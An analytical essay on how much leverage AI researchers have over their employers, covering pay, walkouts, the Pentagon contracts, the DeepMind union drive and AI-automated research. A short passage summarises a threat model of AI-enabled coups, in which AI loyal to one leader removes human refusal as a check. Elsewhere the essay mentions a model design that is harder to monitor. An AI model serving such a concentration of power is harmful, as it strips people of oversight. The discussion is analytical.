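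Pay for top AI researchers rose enormously. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, and doubled the offer after he turned it down. Other press reports put Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first but joined Meta a few months later. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts packages for the most skilled people at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, though the evidence for the billions is weaker.

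Companies can make such offers even as the supply of trained people grows, because a top researcher's judgement affects how a company uses a very large amount of computing. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing. A researcher who makes that spending 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million a year, and one who makes it half a percent more productive is worth $50 million. The laboratory would pay up to $50 million a year more for the better researcher, even if the other were available immediately.

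High offers also don't show that replacing a researcher would take long. In the earlier invented example, each month of delay costs $200 million, so a $250 million package equals the cost of about five weeks of delay. Meta may have valued Deitke at much more than it paid him, so the delay it expected could have been longer, but the offer is consistent with a short one.

Competition among rich employers explains much of the rest. An employer has to offer slightly more than the next bidder would, so pay rises when a second company with billions to spend enters the market, even if no researcher has become harder to replace. The weapons designers of the 1950s were at least as scarce, but there was only one buyer for their work. Competition also makes today's researchers' threats to leave more credible, because they have somewhere else to go. However, the rival may intend to use their work in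 the same way they object to. Large stock grants that staff forfeit by leaving early can also make them reluctant to go.

### How fast new laboratories caught up

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single measure of what a model can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores show roughly how long new groups needed to produce a competitive model.

| Group | Start | Model | Time taken | Score | Leading model for comparison |
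|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 2 years | 147.4 | OpenAI's o3, 147.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | R1, May 2025 version | About 2 years | 142.2 | OpenAI's o3, 147.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | 155.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so Grok 4 and o3 were effectively level. DeepSeek had released the first version of R1 in January 2025, and many people already considered that version competitive.

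Elon Musk founded xAI with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and other established groups. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that training Grok 4 took seven to eight times as much computing as training GPT-5, and Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If so, spending more on chips can make up for some lack of skill, and a company that lost its researchers could continue with weaker replacements at a higher cost. Meta also relied on veterans, building its new group partly by hiring from rivals. It already had data centres and a large AI staff, so its nine months were spent rebuilding a laboratory rather than creating one.

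A company can replace staff by hiring veterans from another, but this would not work if researchers across the industry refused the same job. DeepSeek is a better test of whether newcomers can do the work. The Chinese company grew out of a hedge fund that already had AI staff and chips, but it did not depend on people from American laboratories. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could establish, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had had an American affiliation at some point.

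Zegart and Johnston reject the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with young, inexperienced researchers. A core team of 31 people worked on all five DeepSeek papers they studied, and its members had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's report on its o1 model. The median across all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, so the story has some truth for the wider group. Citations also measure academic standing rather than experience training a frontier model.

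By June 2026, when Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution, DeepSeek had published two more papers and the number of authors had reached 356. Just over half of those with known affiliations had still never worked or studied outside China. The core team still had 31 members. DeepSeek had therefore shown that it could train many people around a stable core, but not that it could replace the core. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek's focus on emerging talent has influenced management at other Chinese laboratories.

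New AI groups have been faster than Livermore, which took four to five years to become a trusted supplier, and a laboratory that lost its researchers would still have its code, data and models. Nine months to two years may therefore overstate the time needed to replace a whole research staff, if experienced people were willing to come. Without them the delay could be much longer, and even nine months would be a serious loss in an industry where a leading model is out of date within months.

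Companies and governments can also fall back on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January; an earlier Epoch estimate was three months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag closer to eight months. Either lag is short enough to limit the harm a walkout could do to an employer that only wants to use a capable model, but a company whose business depends on being ahead is less protected.

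### Published methods and practical skill

Some of this speed comes from copying, which sometimes requires only a hint, as it did for the Soviet physicists who worked out the reactor lattice. With just a high-level description of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model* (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

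Other knowledge, such as the settings for a training run, is secret but easy to write down. The company still has it on file when a researcher leaves, so the researcher can use it to help a rival but cannot deprive the old employer of it. Skill in choosing experiments, and in noticing early that a run is going wrong, is harder to record. Epoch's figures suggest that published methods leave much of this out. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read the same papers as everyone else, but they still use far more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of that computing goes to original research, but some must go to finding out what works.

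### Two accounts of staff power

Belfield attributed the influence of AI staff to their coherent shared culture and to high demand for scarce talent, and he warned that neither was guaranteed. Governments were paying for more doctorates, which take about four years in Britain and six in the United States. He expected the supply of talent to grow, but said staff would lose power only if supply grew faster than demand. He also thought companies might need less skilled people if they turned from research to implementation.

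Demand for leading researchers has so far exceeded supply, but the steady pay of junior staff suggests that their market is less tight. The shared culture is harder to measure, though Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. He also describes staff as a *veto player*, a party whose agreement is needed for change, in the dispute over whether American companies should build autonomous weapons. That veto depends on both the staff's convictions and their scarcity, because managers can overcome it if they find enough people who agree with them.

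The Brookings article, written in early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, goes further, saying that AI researchers may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history" because losing them could be fatal to a laboratory. They often need doctoral-level training, which a company cannot speed up, and star researchers then earned $5 million or more a year. As examples of their power, the article cites resistance to military contracts and the threatened mass departure that brought back OpenAI's dismissed chief executive in 2023.

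The supply argument is sound for the hundred or so people who can extend what models do. It is weaker for the thousands of others whose support a campaign over how models are used would need, and the hundred may not agree with them. The article concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a risky model, and that others replace those who resign, but it adds that the newcomers often have similar ideas. If so, a company that quickly replaces its staff may still face the same objections, unless it starts choosing recruits who will not raise them.

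### What a departing team leaves behind

The three researchers of 2012 could have continued their work almost anywhere with two graphics chips. A team that leaves a frontier laboratory today needs someone else to provide the computing power, because no group of employees can afford enough of it. According to Epoch, the leading companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch concludes that computing power does the most to determine which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better methods and copying probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

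Staff are still a large expense. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) estimated that labour made up 29 to 49 percent of frontier laboratories' total costs. But employees can leave to work elsewhere, and the company keeps its computers when they do, just as the American government kept its plutonium plants when the physicists left in 1945.

Researchers who leave a lab can keep working at the frontier only if a rival or an investor provides the computing power. Investors have done so for several groups, including the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, counted four or five senior researchers at Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up led by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind. Such teams gain a say over their own products, but their former employer can carry on with its plans. Its managers will take a team's threat to found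 a competitor much more seriously if the team has a backer.

Computing can also make a joint walkout more costly. A laboratory that pays $6 billion a year for research computing loses $500 million for every month that nobody can use it. This increases *V* in the formula *p* × *d* × *V* if enough people leave together. Researchers who stay can use the machines for their own experiments, and the company can switch other machines to serving customers. A lone researcher who leaves may free up computing for colleagues.

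Researchers don't need a data centre to threaten to reveal what they know, much as Szilard threatened to publish his reactor paper, but confidentiality agreements make that legally dangerous. Some employers also impose *garden leave*, a period in which people who have resigned remain on the payroll but may not start work elsewhere. FutureSearch expects garden leaves of 6 to 12 months to delay hiring at new laboratories. By the time these researchers start work, open-weight models may already use many of the particular methods they know.

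## 2018–2026: what AI staff have demanded and what they got

In 2023, nearly the whole staff of one AI company threatened to walk out together, which the weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore never did. Groups at Google and elsewhere have tried to stop military contracts since 2018. The table lists the main cases. The number for 2018 comes from The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026), and the journalist Garrison Lovely reports what became of the contract in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The percentages for Google are rough and refer to its whole workforce, most of whom do not train AI models.

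| Date | Staff involved | Demand | Work withheld or threatened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 4,000 at Google (under 5%) | Leave Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone imagery | Several people resigned | Google did not renew the contract in 2019, and Palantir took it over |
| November 2023 | 747 of 770 at OpenAI (97%) | Bring back the chief executive and replace the board | Threat to leave for Microsoft | He returned five days after his dismissal |
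| April 2024 | Protesters at two Google offices (well under 1%) | End a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins | Google dismissed between 28 and about 50 people and kept the contract |
| Early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google (under 1%) and over 100 at OpenAI (about 2%) | No domestic mass surveillance, and no killing without human oversight | No | Both companies signed classified-use deals |
| April 2026 | Over 600 at Google (under 1%) | Refuse classified military work | No | Google signed |
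| From May 2026 | Union members at Google DeepMind in London, where 1,000 to 1,200 staff could be eligible | End American and Israeli military use | "Research strikes" under discussion | Google declined to recognise the unions; ballot still to come on December 1, 2026 |

### The OpenAI revolt

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Senior colleagues had complained about his honesty and about how he handled safety and commercial products. His co-founder Greg Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

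On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman out of the company unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. About 500 people signed initially and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 by the end of the day. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped to remove Altman and now said he regretted it. The directors held out at first, but Altman returned on November 22 after negotiations that Microsoft's chief executive mediated.

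In the formula *p* × *d* × *V*, every term was unusually high. People who leave a job over a principle normally give up their pay, their colleagues and their computing power. OpenAI's staff could expect to keep all three because Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as they wrote in a letter quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. This made their threat to leave credible. If they had left, OpenAI would have had 23 employees and no one to train replacements.

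Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed would have left, because the board gave in before they had to follow through. Signing took some courage when the list was short, but by Monday evening it was riskier not to sign.

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats in the settlement, but OpenAI lost no product, customer or revenue. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were already trying to bring Altman back when the staff threatened to leave, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. It is therefore hard to separate what the staff achieved from what the investors would have achieved anyway.

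A demand to limit how customers use a model would have set staff against investors. Microsoft offered jobs to people who wanted to keep building the same technology under the same leader, and it would have had much less reason to hire 747 people who had walked out to stop a profitable sale. The revolt shows that AI staff can overrule the people in charge of a company within days if they have somewhere to go together. They used that power to restore an executive and remove most of the directors who had dismissed him, so staff with leverage will not necessarily use it to restrain a company.

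### Google's dismissals in 2024

Google responded to protests over Project Nimbus by firing employees. Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government under this contract, worth roughly $1.2 billion. On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more in the following days. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* traces the commonly cited total of about 50 to the protesters' group, No Tech for Apartheid. Google confirmed further dismissals but not how many. It said that everyone it fired had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, but some of them denied this. Fired workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the American labour regulator, but neither side has reported an outcome.

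A sit-in disrupts an office for a day and shows the employer who the organisers are. A company with well over 100,000 staff can replace 50 people as a matter of routine, and the dismissals were a warning to everyone else.

Google also had more to lose by conceding than in 2018, when it could let the Maven contract run out. Before it bid for Nimbus, one of its lawyers had warned that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Employees who object after their company has signed such a contract are asking it to break an agreement. This raises the cost of conceding, *C*, regardless of the employees' skills.

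Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, first heard of Nimbus through news of the dismissals and later joined the union drive there.

### The Pentagon and its seven suppliers

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon broader use of its models without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to staff, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase covered the use that worried him most, in which officials legally buy private data about citizens and have AI build profiles of them.

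The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Lovely, it had previously used that label only for companies tied to governments it considered adversaries. The Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

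Anthropic's management made this decision, so it is not a case of staff forcing an employer to change course. Managers may have expected objections if they signed, but nobody had to threaten anything.

Employees at two rivals tried to keep the Pentagon from playing the companies off against one another. In a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees opposed the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 people at Google later asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work altogether.

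In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Lovely lists six other companies with such deals: OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. A Google spokeswoman said the company still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot*, 2026). Her statement is close to the demand in the joint letter. But critics say the deal contains few enforceable limits, so Google may have given its staff the statement they wanted without giving up any Pentagon business.

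With seven willing suppliers, the Pentagon could lose any one of them and carry on. Even if each company had independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance of all seven refusing would have been 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, leaving the Pentagon a 52 percent chance of finding a supplier. But the companies are not equally good substitutes. If only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX could have done the job, that chance would have fallen to 27 percent.

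A government that can buy elsewhere is freer to punish a company that refuses. In the earlier invented example, a walkout would cost an employer $600 million in expected losses. If the disputed contract is worth $200 million, the employer should give it up to keep its staff. If refusing the government would also cost the employer $800 million in other business, *C* rises to $1 billion and the employer should refuse its staff instead. The staff lose their leverage even though they are as scarce as before. Palantir's takeover of Maven may also have made AI staff less willing to leave.

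Anthropic had some protection because its models were hard to match. By May, Lovely wrote, the hacking abilities of its unreleased Mythos model had made the government more dependent on the company than ever, and both sides were reportedly trying to settle their dispute. That bargaining power belongs to whoever controls the model, and Anthropic would have kept Mythos even if the people who trained it had left.

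### Promises that the companies made willingly

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, connects such commitments with that month's excitement about "Pacing the Frontier", a call to control the speed of AI development. The promises are weak evidence that staff who want more caution have leverage. An employer that already wants what its staff are asking for would agree even if it could replace all of them the next day. A company also gives up little by endorsing restraint for the whole industry, because it can wait for its rivals to move first.

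A burdensome promise with a deadline would be a better test. If one of the companies missed a deadline for bringing in the evaluators, and hired the evaluators only after its staff threatened to stop work, the threat would probably be the reason.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had the most say over how their technology would be used before they sold the company, when they could still refuse to sell. In 2014, by Lovely's account, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, because Facebook would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to the board and promised that no military would use DeepMind's technology. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, they could withhold only their future work, and Google kept them by raising their pay and that of their staff.

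In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its principles. The pledge dated from the Maven protests. The union drive began with that decision, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) polled its members at DeepMind, and 98 percent backed asking Google to recognise it jointly with another union, Unite. Many headlines in May 2026 described this as a vote by DeepMind's British staff to unionise, but most of those staff had not had a vote. Google could truthfully reply that there had been no vote to unionise.

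The members wanted Google to end American and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The formal request was much narrower, concerning bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and was understood to exclude business strategy, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Under British rules, this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

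The talks failed. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a recognition ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that Google had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. This application is separate from the same unions' earlier case covering Google UK Limited, which the committee listed in *CAC Outcome* (2025). Google also agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but it did so after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), and the scarcity of researchers had little to do with it.

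The ballot had still not taken place on December 1, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the electorate at 1,200. Earlier reports ranged from around 1,000 to over 1,000. WIRED's figure of roughly 1,000 covers people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn's seems to cover the whole London office, which probably explains most of the difference. If only the smaller group can vote, some of the researchers Google would find hardest to replace may be excluded.

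The organisers need fewer votes than they would have a year earlier. Since April 2026 a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast, according to a British government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The old rules also required support from 40 percent of everyone eligible, or 480 of 1,200 people. If just over half of them vote, 301 votes in favour would now be enough.

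A union's members are a poor guide to how their colleagues will vote. GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* reports that staff at the video game company rejected recognition by 1,163 votes to 381 in November 2026. DeepMind's staff also disagree about military work. Liguori, who resigned in October 2026 over military contracts, said that most colleagues agreed with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But she found that many accepted the argument for military work in general, that the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

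Google argues that even if the unions win, they could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. To influence military contracts, staff would probably still need to threaten to withhold their work. Organisers have discussed *research strikes*, in which people stop work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. The tactic suits research because managers can't easily tell whether someone is withholding an idea or doesn't have one, which also protects strikers from dismissal. But an employer can concede only to a threat it knows about, so organisers would have to announce the strike while hiding who was taking part. Google might then doubt that many people had joined.

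No such strike seems to have happened. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori held what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop work. She later said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

Employees disagree about how much bargaining power they have. Current and former Google staff told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. But Steinhorn heard at DeepMind that the company had laid no one off in years and worried about people leaving. Both accounts can be right, because a company can have too many staff in general and too few researchers. Steinhorn adds that newcomers may be nearly impossible to train because models change so quickly. But rapid change also makes veterans' knowledge out of date, which helps newcomers catch up.

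The drive and the publicity around it may already have won something. DeepMind's employment contracts forbid researchers from ever disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, the company began looking at amending the clause after Liguori publicised it. Google can make this change without losing customers.

### Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded employees who stay at AI companies should organise. He wrote that employers in most industries can replace organised workers from a large pool, but that skilled AI researchers are so few that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out. He thought they would hardly need official recognition or legal protection, because good researchers are "worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable" and firing them would be a public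 relations disaster.

He suggested demands ranging from whistleblower protection and disclosure of how companies allocate their computing power to a refusal to build certain models. In his main example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that would be harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first. The researchers then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they would, neither company needs to fear losing ground to the other.

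This is a good answer to the problem Los Alamos and Livermore faced, where each laboratory had reason to accept work it disliked because it expected the other to accept it. An agreement between the two staffs makes it more likely that both refuse, and it reduces what each company loses by conceding. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, and that an agreement like his example might be on the edge of what the law allows.

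His claim about irreplaceability is plausible for the hundred or so people who can lead a very large training run. It is harder to accept for other researchers, and their high pay does not prove it. The threat of a dozen departures would also win some demands but not others. If there is an even chance that the twelve will leave, and losing them would delay the company by two months worth $200 million each, the expected loss is $200 million. That is more than enough to make the company accept outside auditors at $20 million a year, but not enough to make it drop a model design it values at $2 billion.

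For staff to have bargaining power, the people who are hardest to replace must also be among those who object. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, so the key researchers were included. A letter signed by 2 percent of the staff may include none of them. Alexander says that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 over a leak, on accusations that he says now seem false. He gives this as a reason to organise, but it also suggests that a company may be willing to lose staff whose work does not make its models more capable.

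Lovely, who also wants AI staff to organise, had been less hopeful about the largest demands. He wrote in May that staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign Pentagon contracts, but he did not expect them to stop the companies from automating AI research, which is what the companies want most. Alexander thinks AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Lovely expected full automation to take longer than people were suggesting in 2026, but he too urged researchers to use their leverage while they still have it.

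## 2025–2026: AI that does AI research, and whether it makes researchers dispensable

A government that wanted to replace a weapons designer had to find or train another person, but AI researchers are building AI that could replace them. *AI-automated research* means AI research and engineering done by AI systems with little or no human work. In May 2026, Lovely told researchers that if they succeed in creating it, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". He called them an irreplaceable part of training better models, but expects companies to substitute computer chips for them once AI can do the research. He therefore thinks AI workers' power is near its peak.

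Training a successor to a scientist who leaves takes years, and the successor may share that scientist's objections. A company that has automated its research could instead start another copy of the system as soon as it had a free computer.

AI safety researchers may lose their leverage at a different time from researchers who make models more capable. One argument from early 2026 was that safety researchers would stay scarce for another 12 to 18 months, after which AI could do much of a junior researcher's work and a threat to leave would mean less. A critic replied that companies might fund safety research only to keep their best capability researchers happy. In that case, safety researchers' leverage would depend on the capability researchers and last until AI replaced them. Another critic insisted that safety researchers have plenty of leverage of their own. On either view, when they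 lose it depends on more than how quickly AI learns to do safety research.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the argument to governments. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and other workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal to that leader alone would no longer need their cooperation, and strikes would lose much of their force. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out legal orders that the engineers might have refused. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

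### While people still do some of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work instant. The project now takes ten days, and people do all the work that remains. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *f* is 0.9, making that share ten times faster speeds up the project about 5.3 times. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than ten times.

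The people who do the last ten days of work could always have stopped the project, because it needed their part. But now each day they refuse to work holds up ten times as much research as before. There may also be fewer of them, which would make it easier to agree on a joint refusal.

The table below extends the earlier invented example of a walkout. If AI raises the value of a month from $200 million to $1.2 billion, a one-month delay costs as much as a six-month delay did before.

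| Who does the research | Chance of leaving (*p*) | Delay in months (*d*) | Value of a month (*V*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 0.5 | 6 | $200 million | $600 million |
| AI does most of it, and the company can replace the remaining people in a month | 0.5 | 1 | $1,200 million | $600 million |
| AI does most of it, and replacing the remaining people takes three months | 0.5 | 3 | $1,200 million | $1,800 million |
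| AI does all of it, and the company needs three days to reorganise | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2,000 million | $100 million |

Leverage may therefore rise and become concentrated in fewer people before it collapses. Staff whose tasks AI takes over early lose their leverage while their colleagues are still gaining it. The people who do the last steps that need a human might not notice any loss until AI can do those steps too.

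Leverage rises in this way only if the people who limit the pace are also hard to replace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck after Claude, the company's AI model, began producing much more code. But many engineers can review code, so a company could replace reviewers who refused to work. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

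A small group is also cheaper to buy off. If ten people could impose the $1.8 billion loss in the table, the company could offer each of them $100 million to stay and still save $800 million. They would gain a say over how the AI is used only if they turned down the money.

Computing can also be the bottleneck. If experiments have to wait for chips, a researcher's absence hurts the company less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of how easily a laboratory can move its chips to other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on its most powerful model, Astra, for security reasons. The computing it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. A walkout by one team might likewise leave few machines idle, especially if colleagues had AI agents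 (programs that carry out tasks on their own) ready to run more experiments.

### How much of the research AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

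Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so they do not mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster.

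In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

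Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude could often correct a researcher's mistake, but it was much less able to replace a researcher who was doing well.

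In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research is done by AI, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to work with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

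OpenAI said that month that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

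Companies chose and reported all these figures themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the best outside check. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

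Lorica also lists reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other laboratories' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing this evidence would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

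Anthropic's own staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the staff were right, they were losing most of their extra speed at steps that had not sped up, such as waiting for colleagues or computers.

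METR had criticised similar surveys earlier in the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. METR's later findings fit that objection. Anthropic was advancing faster while its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and under those conditions a refusal by the remaining people would set the company back more.

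It is uncertain how long those conditions will last. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The blog post that quotes her, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop, found that specialists disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research is. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that progress will stall because more computing and data cannot produce a great researcher's judgement.

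### Hiring fewer beginners

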